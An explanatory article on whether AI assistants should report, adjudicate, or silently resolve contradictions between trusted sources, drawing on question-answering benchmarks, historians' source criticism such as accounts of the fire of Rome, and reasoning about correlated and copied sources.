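# Whether AI assistants should report or resolve contradictions between authoritative sources

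## What a conflict between sources is and how an assistant can respond

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions in ordinary language. For factual questions, it usually draws on sources such as encyclopedias, official registers, medical guidelines, research papers and news reports. Even sources that people have good reason to trust often contradict one another. When they do, the assistant can tell the user about the contradiction, resolve it openly, or give one answer without mentioning it. Language model researchers have studied this choice only in the past few years, but historians and researchers who write medical reviews have worked on older forms of the problem for much longer.

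### Where an assistant's answer comes from

After training on a very large body of text, a language model can state much of what the text contained without looking anything up. This is the model's own knowledge, which researchers also call parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It goes out of date once training ends, so commercial assistants commonly add retrieval, which means they fetch documents when a user asks a question and answer from them.

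*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study of search results that disagree, used a typical procedure for answering questions from search results. The question goes to a search engine, which returns up to ten pages. Software cuts each page into overlapping passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), scores each passage for how closely it matches the question, and keeps the best. The model then receives the question and the passages and writes an answer, though no step in the procedure checks whether the passages agree.

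*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) adopts an earlier survey's list of three places where conflict can enter this process. The first is between the documents. Such conflicts occur even within a single edited work like Wikipedia. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a French nobleman, born in 1492, who received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table of the dukes dates the title's creation to 1492. The paper attributes such errors to outdated text, editors who do not know what related articles contain, and ordinary mistakes.

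Second, a document can conflict with the model's own knowledge. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Andy Jassy heads Amazon Web Services, then retrieves a document that names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. The document is right in that case, but a document can also be wrong when the model's knowledge is correct. In May 2024, a search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce, based on a joke in a forum thread. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) points out that the model had learned in training that this was bad advice, but its answer gave no sign of the conflict.

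The third kind of conflict is inside the model. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) explains that a model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes slightly, mainly because its training text contained both answers.

Neither documents nor a model's memory is reliable enough to be preferred by default when the two conflict. Pham and Tran tested this by asking the same questions and changing only the facts supplied with them. They scored each method by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. With one model, methods that followed the supplied facts, or let the model choose between them and its memory, scored 64 to 72 when the facts were correct and −57 to −74 when a false answer had replaced the true one. The same model got 43.4% of the questions right and 44.6% wrong using memory alone.

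### What counts as a conflict

A source conflict exists when two or more sources that a careful reader would trust answer the same question in ways that cannot all be true or, in the case of advice, cannot all be followed. Cattan and colleagues show conflicting advice in search results on whether fasting helps people with diabetes. One page describes fasting as an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes, and another advises people with diabetes against it.

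Many differences between sources are not conflicts. If one page says the Titanic sailed on April 10, 1912 and another says April 1912, the two agree. The grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) make a similar distinction. They count contradictory facts, significantly different figures and opposing conclusions as conflicts, but not extra detail, different phrasing or compatible additions.

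Apparent conflicts are harder to spot. These are differences that disappear once someone specifies the date, the definition, the population or the question itself. Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?" and got short extracts with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955, among others. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a first car. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* that each cause of disagreement calls for its own response.

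### Four ways to respond

Suppose a user asks for the founding year of Elmsted, a fictional town. The national register of municipalities gives 1284, and the county register of historic towns gives 1312. Both registers are official and use the same definition of founding, so at least one is wrong. The assistant has four options.

| Response | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Report | "The national register gives 1284, but the county register gives 1312." |
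| Adjudicate | "1284. The county register gives 1312, but it cites no document, and the national register cites the founding charter." |
| Silent resolution | "1284." |
| Decline to answer | "I can't give you a reliable founding year for Elmsted." |

An assistant reports a conflict when it tells the user that the sources disagree and what each one contains. The report may include a view ("the earlier year looks more likely to me") as long as it still presents both years as possible. An assistant adjudicates when it decides which source is right and tells the user that it made a choice and why. It resolves the conflict silently when it gives one answer as if the sources agreed.

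Silent resolution can still give the correct answer. If the charter is genuine, "1284" is correct, and open adjudication would have given the same year. But the user does not see the other year or the reason for rejecting it, so a user who knows that the charter is a forgery would have no reason to mention it.

An assistant can also resolve a contradiction silently by blending the sources. If it writes "around 1300", it gives a date that neither register contains. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research tool, says that a synthesis of several papers must bring disagreements between their values to the surface "rather than silently averaging" them. Another form of silent resolution is to leave out exceptions. In September 2025, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked the search assistant Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated (*ConflictScore*, 2026). It retrieved pages that recommended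 vaccination and pages that listed exceptions, such as severe allergies, and answered that the recommendation held for everyone. That answer was misleading for a reader with a severe allergy, even if one could argue that the pages do not really contradict each other, since a general recommendation can have exceptions.

Declining is the only response that tells the user neither a year nor that the sources disagree. It makes sense where a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. Pham and Tran's scoring reflects this by giving one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention. For Elmsted, declining seems a waste, since the assistant has two candidate years and the names of the registers that supplied them.

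There is some evidence about which of the four responses models tend to choose by default. Kurfali and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hid three mutually exclusive statements in long documents and asked models about them. The models almost always picked one without signaling any uncertainty. The contradictions were artificial, and the models are now at least a year old.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues tested newer models on 100 contested questions with real web pages. Between 50% and 56% of the individual claims in the models' answers had at least one retrieved page supporting them and at least one contradicting them. Instructing the models to give a balanced answer barely changed this share, which went from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4-Mini. An answer can make a contested claim and mention the dispute in the next sentence, so the share doesn't measure how often answers leave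 disputes out. But the result suggests that asking for balance is not enough.

### How often sources conflict

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found that Google results supported conflicting answers to about 25% of roughly 1,500 factual questions, all of which an earlier dataset, AmbigQA, had labeled unambiguous. For each question, a paid annotator was shown up to ten results and answered from each one separately. A question counted as conflicting if any two results supported different answers. The conflicting questions had 2.47 different answers on average. Conflicts occurred in about 20% of questions beginning with "who" and almost 40% of those beginning with "how". The 25% figure recurs in Liu and Roth and in Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, but Siyi Liu is the first author of all three papers, so the repetition is not independent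 confirmation.

This is a loose test, as the team acknowledges, because two answers only have to differ, not logically contradict each other. The annotators also worked from the short extracts that Google displays, which can leave out relevant details, as the Toyota case shows. Each question had a single annotator. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, agreement on whether a conflict existed was 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is decent but leaves room for a fair number of disputed cases, so some of the 25% are probably only apparent conflicts. The pages were also chosen because Google ranked them highly, not because they were authoritative.

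Pham and Tran mention that 57% of web queries retrieve contradicting paragraphs, citing Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking LLM's capability in reasoning over conflicting web references*. That is more than twice the 25% figure, which covers only factual questions with one right answer. A higher share would be expected if the 57% also covers contested questions or questions with several right answers. Pham and Tran don't explain how Yuan and colleagues chose the queries or what counted as a contradiction, and either choice can change the figure a lot.

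How much the selection of questions matters is easy to see from the benchmark that Cattan and colleagues built. They flagged 297 of its 458 queries as conflicting, or 65%. But they had chosen queries from datasets known for conflicts, and they warn that the proportions need not reflect what a search engine's users meet. Their count is also generous. In 115 of the 297 cases the different answers could all be right together. Without those, 182 queries remain, or 40%. In 62 more the answer had changed over time and some pages were out of date, and if these go too the share falls to 26%. (That this lands next to the other team's 25% is a coincidence.)

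The lowest figures come from Semnani and colleagues, who looked for contradictions within Wikipedia alone. They drew 700 facts at random, used software to flag 44 as possibly inconsistent, and confirmed 23 by hand, or 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of 1.7 points either way. In AmbigQA, which also supplied the questions behind the 25% figure, 4.0% of the answers contradicted something elsewhere in Wikipedia. Both figures are lower bounds, since the software misses some contradictions. The gap between 4% and 25% must come partly from the stricter test and partly from the move from one edited encyclopedia to ten assorted web pages. Neither study measured how often two sources that a careful reader would trust contradict each other. That rate may well lie between the two figures for plain factual questions, and is surely higher for contested medical or historical ones.

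### Too much doubt or a hidden choice

If around a quarter of simple factual questions turn up more than one answer, an assistant that reported every difference would be tiresome to use. It could also have resolved many of those differences itself. For example, among the search results that Cattan and colleagues collected, one page says the fifth season of *Prison Break* ran from April 4 to May 30, 2017, and another gives May 30 as the release date. The second writer probably mistook the date of the last episode for that of the first. The assistant can infer this because it has both pages, while a user who is given two dates and no explanation has to go and find them. People who see a warning about a television series every day may also stop reading warnings and miss one about a drug.

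One reason not to resolve every conflict is that people settle conflicts on different grounds. When Liu, Ning and colleagues asked their annotators why they had preferred one answer, the most common reason was that most of the results supported it. Others went by the reputation of the website or their own common sense, and a few by the date. These grounds can lead to different answers. The most common one often can't be applied, because in 71% of the conflicting questions no answer had the support of half the results. If an assistant silently resolves such a conflict, the user cannot tell which of these grounds, or what mixture of them, it used.

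How much a conflict between sources matters depends on what the user wants the answer for. Liu, Ning and colleagues cite a survey in which about 23% of pregnant women had found conflicting medical information on different websites. A woman in that position may prefer the more cautious advice even if the other is more likely to be right, but she can only make that choice if she hears both. The stakes are lower in the Elmsted case, but the user's purpose still matters. Someone writing a pub quiz needs only one year, while a town council planning the 750th anniversary needs to know that it could fall in either 2034 or 2062. Both may type the same question, and the assistant often has no other information about what they need.

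## Checking whether the sources really disagree

Before an assistant decides how to handle a contradiction, it should check that there is one. In *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008) collected pairs of sentences from the web that appeared to contradict each other, and were surprised to find that most were consistent. In one pair, one sentence said Mozart was born in Salzburg and the other said he was born in Austria. They point out that a program needs background knowledge to recognize that both are true. A current language model can identify Salzburg as a city in Austria, but it can still mistake consistent statements for a contradiction when the missing fact is a date or definition that only the full document contains.

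### An ordered check

An assistant that finds two different answers can work through six questions:

1. Do both sources answer the question that the user asked?
2. Are they about the same thing or event?
3. Do they describe the same date?
4. Do they use the same definition and the same unit?
5. Do they cover the same population?
6. Do the answers still differ once the assistant has read both documents in full?

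The conflict between the sources is real if the answer to all six questions is yes. A single no makes the conflict only apparent, and the assistant can stop there, since there is little point in comparing the definitions on two pages about different events. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which grades models' answers for internal contradictions, uses a similar list. It counts two claims as contradictory only if they concern the same object under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same measurement convention, and cannot both be true.

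Two pages may seem to disagree because one of them answers a different question. When Cattan and colleagues searched for "Where do peaches come from?", several pages named China, where the fruit originated, but one writer said the best peaches they had ever eaten came from a farm in California. The writer may well be right about the farm, but that doesn't answer the user's question.

One question is whether the sources describe the same thing or event. Toyota's several founding years, for example, turned out to belong to different events. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) argued in *Finding Contradictions in Text* that software for detecting contradictions has to settle this question above all, because two texts about different events cannot contradict each other.

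Counts often differ because they describe different dates. An assistant asked how many people have visited the International Space Station may find 244 (as of September 2021), 258 (as of May 2022) and 279 (as of March 2024). All three can be right, since the total only grows. The assistant needs to check the date each figure describes, which may differ from the date of publication, because a page from 2024 can repeat a count from 2021.

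"Who has the biggest airport?" has two good answers because "biggest" has more than one definition. King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia covers the most land, nearly 300 square miles, and Hartsfield-Jackson in Atlanta handles the most passengers. A page that lists King Fahd at 776 square kilometers agrees with the first figure but uses a different unit. Definitions differ in textbooks too. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes software that found 19 contradictions in three physics textbooks, such as different formulas for the momentum of ordinary objects (p = mv) and of photons (p = h/λ). The paper counts all 19 as genuine, but by the definitions used here they are apparent conflicts, because each formula is correct in its own domain. The paper proposes adding the domain to each statement.

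The population is the group of people, places or things that a statement covers. In the search results for "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?", one page says that bus lanes might make the bus faster in many areas, and another cites a study that found driving twice as fast for commuters in the United States. Both statements can be true because they cover different populations. Medical studies often differ in this way, and Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues (2026), in *BioDivergence*, list a dozen possible causes, including the patients, the place and the laboratory protocol.

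Reading the full document comes last on the list because it takes the most work, but it often supplies the evidence for the other answers, as it did for Toyota. An assistant that works from extracts should therefore open the documents as soon as it cannot tell what date, definition or population a figure refers to. Even in the study by Cattan and colleagues, both the annotators and the models saw only the best-matching passage of each page.

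An assistant can also be too quick to reconcile its sources, since almost any two statements can be made compatible with enough imagination. *Semantic Commit* (2025), which deals with contradictory entries in an AI system's memory, accepts a reconciliation only under a normal reading of both statements, so two remarks about Alice can't be reconciled by supposing that there are two Alices. *TVIR* (2026), which includes a rubric for grading AI-generated reports, counts two values for the same quantity as a contradiction unless the report explains the difference, for example by a different subsample or date. In the Elmsted case, an assistant could imagine that the town received its charter in 1284 and its walls in 1312. But nothing in either register supports this, and both use the same definition of founding, so the conflict is real. If the registers gave no definition, the assistant could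 say that the registers might use different definitions, but it should not present that guess as the explanation.

### Five categories and the responses they call for

The six questions separate real conflicts from apparent ones. Cattan and colleagues also sort differences by cause and specify a required response for each. Their benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 queries with an average of 9.2 search results each. Two annotators with expertise in linguistics labeled every query independently and settled their disagreements by discussion, and a third reviewed the result. To save reading time, the annotators saw a short answer that a Gemini model had generated from each page, but they were told to ignore it if it looked wrong.

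| Category | Queries | Example | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without expressing doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Who has the biggest airport? | Combine the answers, but not as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Say that the sources disagree and summarize each side neutrally |
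| Outdated information | 62 | How many people have been on the International Space Station? | Give the most recent answer; mentioning older ones is optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the inaccurate source and answer from reliable ones |

Answers count as complementary information if one person could reasonably agree with all of them at once. Most apparent conflicts are of this kind, though differences of date usually count as outdated information. When opinions conflict, the assistant is required to report the disagreement. When the conflict comes from misinformation, the assistant is in effect required to resolve it without telling the user. The paper's example of a good answer about *Prison Break* gives April 4, 2017 and leaves out the May 30 date on another page. An assistant could therefore get full marks on misinformation without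 ever telling a user that a source was wrong.

### How well models recognize the cause

Cattan and colleagues gave five models the category definitions, some examples and the search results, and asked them to name the category. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 65.3%, and the others scored between 53.1% and 60.5%. A model that always answered "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

The researchers then had the models answer the queries, and a language model judged whether each answer responded in the required way. With a plain prompt, which asked only for a concise answer with citations, 59% to 68% of the answers did. That share rose by 9 points on average when the models named the category before answering, and by about 24 points when they were given the true category. For queries with a single correct answer, 86% to 94% of the responses contained it under every prompt. The labels therefore mainly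 changed how the models presented a disagreement, and had little effect on whether they gave the correct answer.

Almost all of the gain from naming the category first came from queries with conflicting opinions, at least for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, the only model with published results by category. In this mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It answered 73.3% of the conflicting-opinion queries correctly, up from 36.2%, which is about 43 more answers out of 115. It lost about six answers on queries without a conflict, and its results in the other categories hardly changed. The researchers also read 40 of the model's failed answers. Those on contested questions typically presented a single view or leaned heavily toward one, while those on settled questions often hedged needlessly.

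Even when given the true category, the model responded correctly to only 80.3% of the queries with outdated or false information. This is less surprising given that a label like "misinformation" indicates that some page is wrong but not which one.

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. In October 2026, Khatri and colleagues tested newer ones on 406 of the queries, using the other 52 to choose their settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right category for 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same queries. (In their tests, the older model scored 60.7% on all 458 queries, not the published 65.3%. Google may have changed the model, or the two teams may have formatted the search results differently.) More thinking did not help Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 66.7% at its default thinking level. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, so the strongest models of late 2026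 may well do better.

It isn't clear how much room for improvement is left, because people also disagree about the categories. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied the same five categories to 943 sets of search results. Two reviewers agreed on the category in 83.5% of them, even though both had seen a label proposed by language models. In 171 cases, at least one reviewer changed that label. The labels in CONFLICTS are probably more reliable, because they went through discussion and a further review. But if a second person would match them only about 85% of the time, a score of 70% is only about 15 points below human performance.

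The benefit of knowing the category is even less certain. Khatri and colleagues repeated the answering test with the same plain prompt, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the required response.

| Study and judge | No category given | Category predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash | True category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattan and colleagues, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7 | 75.1 | 88.0 |
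| Khatri and colleagues, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.9 | 91.6 | 95.3 |
| Khatri and colleagues, judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.1 | 89.7 | 96.8 |

The gain from the true category was 22 points in the original study but only 6 or 7 in the later one. The main reason seems to be that the later study's judge, which used a different prompt, passed far more of the plain answers. On contested questions, it passed 82.4% of them, compared with 36.2% in the original study for the same model with thinking on. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, a predicted category didn't help at all.

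Mishra and colleagues found an even smaller effect. Giving the correct category to models they had already trained to handle conflicts improved the responses by 1.3 points on average. When judging whether a response was the right one, their automatic judges agreed with people at 0.41 (1 is perfect), and people agreed with one another at 0.67. The correct category helped in all three studies, but the 36.2% and the 24 points depend so much on the judge that they show little about how assistants behave in general.

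### Whether the check needs a language model

An assistant would have to run this check on every search, so its cost matters. Khatri and colleagues compared the Gemini models with 11 decision models. A decision model receives a text and a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing anything. The 11 models scored between 50.0% and 67.0% when choosing among the five categories. Ten of them did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, within the margin of error. The most expensive cost $0.41 per thousand queries, against $1.66 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

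Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more accurate than eight of the 11 decision models. But a developer can let a decision model label every query and send Gemini only the quarter it is least sure of. For eight of the 11, this combination did about as well as Gemini alone at 25% to 37% of the cost, although a test with 406 queries could easily miss a loss of a few points. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers, labels from ten of the 11 decision models produced the required response about as often as Gemini's own labels did. So most queries don't need a language model to identify the category, but the hard ones still seem to benefit from one.

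The same study also gives a reason for caution about step-by-step checks like the one above. When the team split the choice of category into five yes/no questions, such as whether the results give different answers and whether all of those answers could be correct, and combined the replies with a formula, every decision model became less accurate, by 10 to 24 points. One of them, Jev 1.13, was almost as likely to say that all the answers could be correct on contested topics as on questions with several right answers, and it labeled 89 of the 102 contested queries as complementary. Putting the question about contested topics first restored that model's accuracy, but none of the 11 models did significantly better this way than when asked for the category directly.

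An assistant should have to name the difference in date, definition or population that separates the sources before it calls a conflict only apparent, because the question "could both be right?" evidently tends to get a yes. The decision models had to answer without writing out their reasoning or pointing to a passage, so an ordered check might still work when an assistant carries it out with the documents open.

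Khatri and colleagues also tested what the labels depend on. Removing the publication dates from the search results, or adding a ranking by date, made no significant difference to accuracy in any of 22 tests. The models seem to recognize old information from phrases like "as of" and "former". Shuffling the results mattered more, changing the predicted category for between 5% and 42% of queries, depending on the decision model, and for 9.4% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini also changed its label on 3.4% of queries when the input stayed the same. Overall accuracy mostly stayed the same after shuffling, so the effect is easy to miss, but the response a user gets can depend on the order in which a search engine lists the pages.

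### Where the categories break down

Five cases of misinformation are too few for a reliable measurement. Khatri and colleagues think the category is small because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. To get more cases, they took 96 queries without a conflict and changed the answer on one page to a plausible wrong one. Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 52% of the altered sets as misinformation and 28% as having no conflict. The decision models labeled between 7% and 67% as misinformation, and those with the highest rates also raised the most false alarms. Only one page in each set was wrong, which probably made the task easier than spotting an error that several pages have copied.

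Classifying information as outdated assumes that newer information is right. This works for the space station, where the count can only grow and the latest figure replaces the others. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses different categories (factual, temporal and opinion) but also puts the latest source first when a difference is due to time. Its example is a 2010 vitamin D guideline that recommends 400 units and a 2020 guideline that recommends 600 to 800. The later guideline presumably replaces the earlier one if the same body issued both, but the earlier one may still be in force if different bodies did. A recent date is an even weaker reason to prefer a source on a historical fact. If Elmsted's county register, which cites no document, were newer than the national one, preferring the latest source would favor the year with less evidence behind it.

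The boundary between fact and opinion is also hard to draw. Wang and colleagues' classifier correctly identified the type of conflict 74.3% of the time when a language model had planted the conflicts, and 65.7% of the time on questions that were already ambiguous. Opinions were the hardest type to recognize. Annotators for CONFLICTS could choose "other" if no category fitted, but none ever did. Cattan and colleagues take this as a sign that their list of categories is complete, but we would expect the same result if the categories overlapped and most cases fitted more than one.

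The conflict over *Prison Break*, where one page gives the date of the last episode, May 30, as the release date, could be labeled either misinformation or complementary information. If the May date is misinformation, the assistant should answer "April 4, 2017" and leave out May 30. The researchers count an answer with both dates as a failure if it presents May 30 as the release date. But "come out" could also mean that the whole season was available, in which case the dates are complementary and the right answer is that the season ran from April 4 to May 30. A user who wants to watch it in one go needs the later date. Misinformation is the more natural label, though the choice matters little here.

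The choice of label matters more in an example from the prompt that explains the categories to the models. The example illustrates misinformation with the question "What is the capital of Israel?", giving Jerusalem as the correct answer and Tel Aviv as the incorrect one. Israel's government sits in Jerusalem and regards the city as the capital, but most other countries do not recognize it as the capital and keep their embassies in or near Tel Aviv. If the disagreement is labeled "misinformation", the assistant ignores the page that disagrees, whereas if it is labeled "conflicting opinions", the assistant has to explain the dispute over the city's status. Khatri and colleagues copied the prompt word for word, so their models saw the same example.

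Cattan and colleagues also chose which responses to require, and other researchers disagree with some of those choices. Mishra and colleagues kept the five categories but want an assistant to correct misinformation explicitly and explain briefly why it is wrong. They also want it to say which sources are outdated, which Cattan and colleagues leave optional. The model answer about *Prison Break* would fail under their rules because it never mentions May 30. On contested questions, they let an assistant take a side if the evidence strongly supports one, while Cattan and colleagues require it to stay neutral. A high score on CONFLICTS therefore means that an assistant follows one team's view of how to respond to conflicting sources. That view seems reasonable for a television series, but leaving out a wrong drug dose without comment is riskier, since the user may already have seen it elsewhere.

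The categories are of limited help with Elmsted because an assistant can't yet tell which one applies. One of the registers may be out of date or wrong, or historians may disagree about the founding, which would count as conflicting opinions. To tell which, the assistant has to find out where each register got its year.

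## Tracing where each source got its information

Historians use source criticism to settle conflicts like the one over Elmsted. Before comparing two sources, they decide what to trust each one on, based on its origin, its purpose and the sources its author used.

### The historian's procedure

The German historian Ernst Bernheim described the method in a textbook of 1889. Langlois and Seignobos (1906), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, which first appeared in French in 1898, go through it in a fixed order. They start with restoring the text and identifying its author, then ask what the author meant, and then judge the author's good faith and accuracy. For an assistant with two conflicting sources, the procedure comes down to five steps:

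1. Establish what the source is, who made it and when, and whether this is its original form.
2. Ask how close the author was to the event.
3. Ask what the author wanted.
4. Find out whom the author copied.
5. Only then compare the sources.

Comparing the sources comes last because it easily turns into counting them. An assistant that finds 1312 on four pages and 1284 on one will tend to prefer 1312, even if all four go back to the county register.

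Suppose the national register dates from 1998 and took its year from the founding charter. The charter is better evidence than the register because it was produced at the founding, seven centuries earlier. But suppose the charter survives only in a copy that the town council made in 1390, during a lawsuit over market rights. The council stood to gain from proving that its rights were old, and some medieval towns and monasteries forged charters for such purposes. The county register cites nothing, but its entry misspells the founder's name in the same way as a local history from 1874, so it probably drew on that book. The assistant should therefore weigh the copied charter against the 1874 history instead of comparing the two registers, though the choice is still hard.

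Most of what an assistant retrieves is second-hand. For such sources, the American historian Louis Gottschalk recommended asking whose testimony the writer relies on, whether the writer reproduced it accurately as a whole and, if not, which details are accurate. He pointed out that historians, unlike law courts, do not discard hearsay merely because it is hearsay.

### Rules that historians dispute

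Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier, in *From Reliable Sources* (2001), list seven rules that they trace to Bernheim and to Langlois and Seignobos. One of them allows historians to consider an event proven if all the sources agree on it. Later writers thought this too credulous, and it clearly fails if the sources all copied the same mistake. Another rule lets historians trust a whole text if outside evidence confirms parts of it and nothing can confirm the rest. Gottschalk's rule was nearly the opposite: test each detail separately, however credible the author is in general. David Hackett Fischer complained in *Historians' Fallacies* (1970) that historians neither agree on specific standards of proof nor widely observe them. (Medical researchers rely much more on formal rankings of evidence, partly because their sources are studies of a few standard types.)

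Gottschalk's rule seems better for an assistant. A national register of municipalities may be excellent on current boundaries but poor on thirteenth-century founding dates, since its staff check the boundaries every year and may have looked up each founding date only once. Ranking official registers above newspapers in general is a reasonable starting point, but it can't replace checking the particular statement.

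Historians also disagree about how far back to trace a claim. The French historian Fustel de Coulanges accepted nothing until he had read the documents himself. Langlois and Seignobos thought this impossible for any large subject, and advised reading other historians for their proofs rather than their conclusions. An assistant usually can't visit the archive that holds Elmsted's charter, but it can follow this advice by checking whether a page offers any evidence for the date it gives.

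### The fire of Rome

In July of AD 64, a fire that started in shops beside the Circus Maximus spared only four of Rome's fourteen districts. Three long accounts survive. Tacitus, writing about fifty years later, begins his account (*Annals* 15.38) by saying it is uncertain whether the fire was an accident or the emperor Nero's crime, because his sources gave both versions. Suetonius, writing soon after Tacitus, and Cassius Dio, about a century later, state as fact that Nero had the city burned.

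Suetonius and Dio hold Nero guilty and Tacitus leaves the question open, but tracing their sources gives reasons not to rely on that count. Tacitus was about eight years old in 64, and the other two were not yet born. Dio's account of these years survives mainly in a summary by an eleventh-century monk. All three wrote after Nero's fall, when his name stood for tyranny and nobody had a reason to defend him. Tacitus names Cluvius Rufus, Fabius Rusticus and Pliny the Elder as sources for Nero's reign. Their histories are lost, but many scholars think that Suetonius and Dio used some of them too. If so, Suetonius and Dio may both have taken the claim that Nero was guilty from the same lost book.

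Someone who reads only Suetonius and Dio never learns that an earlier authority called the fire an accident. They also never learn, as Tacitus reports, that Nero was in Antium, about 50 km away, when the fire started, or that he opened his gardens to the homeless and lowered the price of grain. Suetonius says former consuls caught Nero's servants with torches on the consuls' own estates and did not dare stop them. Tacitus also describes men who threw torches and shouted that they had authority to do so, but he adds that they may have wanted to loot more freely. Tacitus reports the story that Nero sang while Rome burned as a rumor, while Suetonius and Dio report it as fact, though they place the performance on different buildings.

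Most modern historians think the fire was probably an accident. Fires were common in Rome, this one began close to a full moon, when arsonists would have been easy to see, and it destroyed Nero's own palace. But according to Tacitus, an officer on trial for conspiracy the following year called Nero an arsonist to his face, so the accusation was not a later invention. Edward Champlin argued in *Nero* (2003) that the emperor was responsible. Tacitus largely left the question open, and the surviving evidence can't settle it.

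Earlier in the *Annals* (13.20), Tacitus promised to follow his authorities where they agreed and to give their differing versions under their names. But he names none of them in his account of the fire, so nobody can now check whether the authorities who blamed Nero were independent of one another. If an assistant writes "sources disagree" without naming the sources, its user can't check their independence either.

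### Printing the rejected reading

Editors of ancient texts resolve conflicts between sources and disclose them on the same page. Handwritten copies of a work differ, and some passages make no sense in any of them. The editor prints the wording that seems right and lists the rejected wordings in footnotes called the critical apparatus, with an abbreviation for the manuscript or scholar each came from.

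In his account of the fire, Tacitus writes that Nero blamed the Christians (15.44). In most editions, he then says that they "were convicted" (*convicti sunt*) less of arson than of hatred of the human race. The oldest manuscript, from the eleventh century, has *coniuncti sunt*, "were joined", which fits the sentence badly. An editor who prints *convicti* puts *coniuncti* in the critical apparatus. Most readers never look there and still get a readable text. A reader who doubts the editor's choice can find the other word in a few seconds.

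In an AI assistant, this would be called open adjudication, and it takes very little of the reader's attention. But the notes are usually too brief to give reasons. An assistant can do better by adding a sentence of explanation, as the Elmsted answer does when it mentions the charter.

Editors also ignore any manuscript that is merely a copy of another surviving one when deciding what the author wrote. Most scholars believe that the later manuscripts of this part of the *Annals* all descend from the eleventh-century one. If they are right, thirty later manuscripts with *coniuncti* would be no better evidence for the word than one.

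### Why copies count only once

Suppose a question has two possible answers that are initially equally likely, and every source gets such questions right 80% of the time. A source is then four times as likely to give an answer if it is true as if it is false (80% against 20%), so each source that supports an answer multiplies that answer's odds by 4. If three sources give answer A and one gives answer B, the odds of A are 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. But if the three all copied one original, they count as one source, and the odds are 4 ÷ 4, or even.

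Many real sources are only partly independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) describes a simple model for these cases. Several reports draw on one origin, which may be wrong, and each report can add its own error. The correlation measures how strongly the reports tend to be right or wrong together, from 0 for independent reports to 1 for copies. For the 80% example, the model gives the following results.

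| Correlation among the three agreeing sources | Odds for their answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Three independent sources would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time, but even a correlation of 0.3 raises this to 6.6%, which removes most of the advantage of having three. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat sources as independent just because their wording differs. Three encyclopedias whose writers all read the same standard history may be closer to one source than to three.

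Sources also differ in quality. If the lone source in the example is right 95% of the time, the odds are almost 5 to 1 in its favor when the other three are copies, and only 3.4 to 1 against it when they are independent.

### Recognizing a copy

Copying is common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used software to search 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 for nearly identical text at different outlets, and found a near-copy for 18.9% of them. The real share is probably higher, since the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and must have left out the copies of many articles. In a check of 150 matched pairs, 27 were false matches caused by shared page elements such as login notices. Of the 123 genuine pairs, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, and 22 were licensed from another outlet.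 Most of the rest reproduced a press release.

Rewording makes copies much harder to detect. The software recognized none of the copies that three language models had rewritten. The team therefore tried a second test, which classifies the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates, numbers and quotations are new. This caught 91% of the rewrites by one model and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But when journalists rewrite an agency story or a press release, they usually add details of their own, and the test caught only 17% of those articles.

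An assistant can also look for shared mistakes, as editors do with manuscripts. Two independent writers will often agree on a true date but seldom misspell a name in the same way. Credit lines and links help too, and when two pages match closely, their publication dates show which one could have copied the other.

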